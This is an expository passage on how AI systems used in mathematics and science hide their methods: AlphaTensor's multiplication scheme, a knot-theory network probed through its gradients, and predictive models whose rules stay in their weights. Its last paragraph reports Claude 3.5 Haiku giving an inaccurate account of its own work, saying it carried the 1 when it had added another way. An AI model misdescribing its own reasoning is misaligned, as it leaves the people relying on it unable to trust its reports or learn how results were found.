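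A network can be trained to output an algorithm only if someone can specify what a good one looks like. AlphaTensor's designers knew how to check a multiplication method and count its steps. The network in the knot study output only signatures, and the mathematicians didn't know in advance to ask about a slope. They used the network's gradients to learn which quantities to study. A network trained to make predictions about cells or galaxies likewise outputs only those predictions, and any rule it uses stays in its weights unless somebody extracts it.

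A system's output can also omit how the system found it. AlphaTensor's result is a list of multiplications and additions. Readers can't tell from the list why 47 multiplications are enough, how to find a similar method for larger matrices, or how the network chose which of an enormous number of moves to try. The network's ability to choose moves might be more valuable than any one of its results, and nobody has turned it into a procedure that people can follow.

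A language model's explanation of how it found a proof may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, but it had used a different method. A wrong explanation wouldn't make the proof invalid, since validity depends only on the proof's steps. It would matter to a mathematician who wanted to learn how to find the next proof, or to know whether the main idea came from a paper in the training data.
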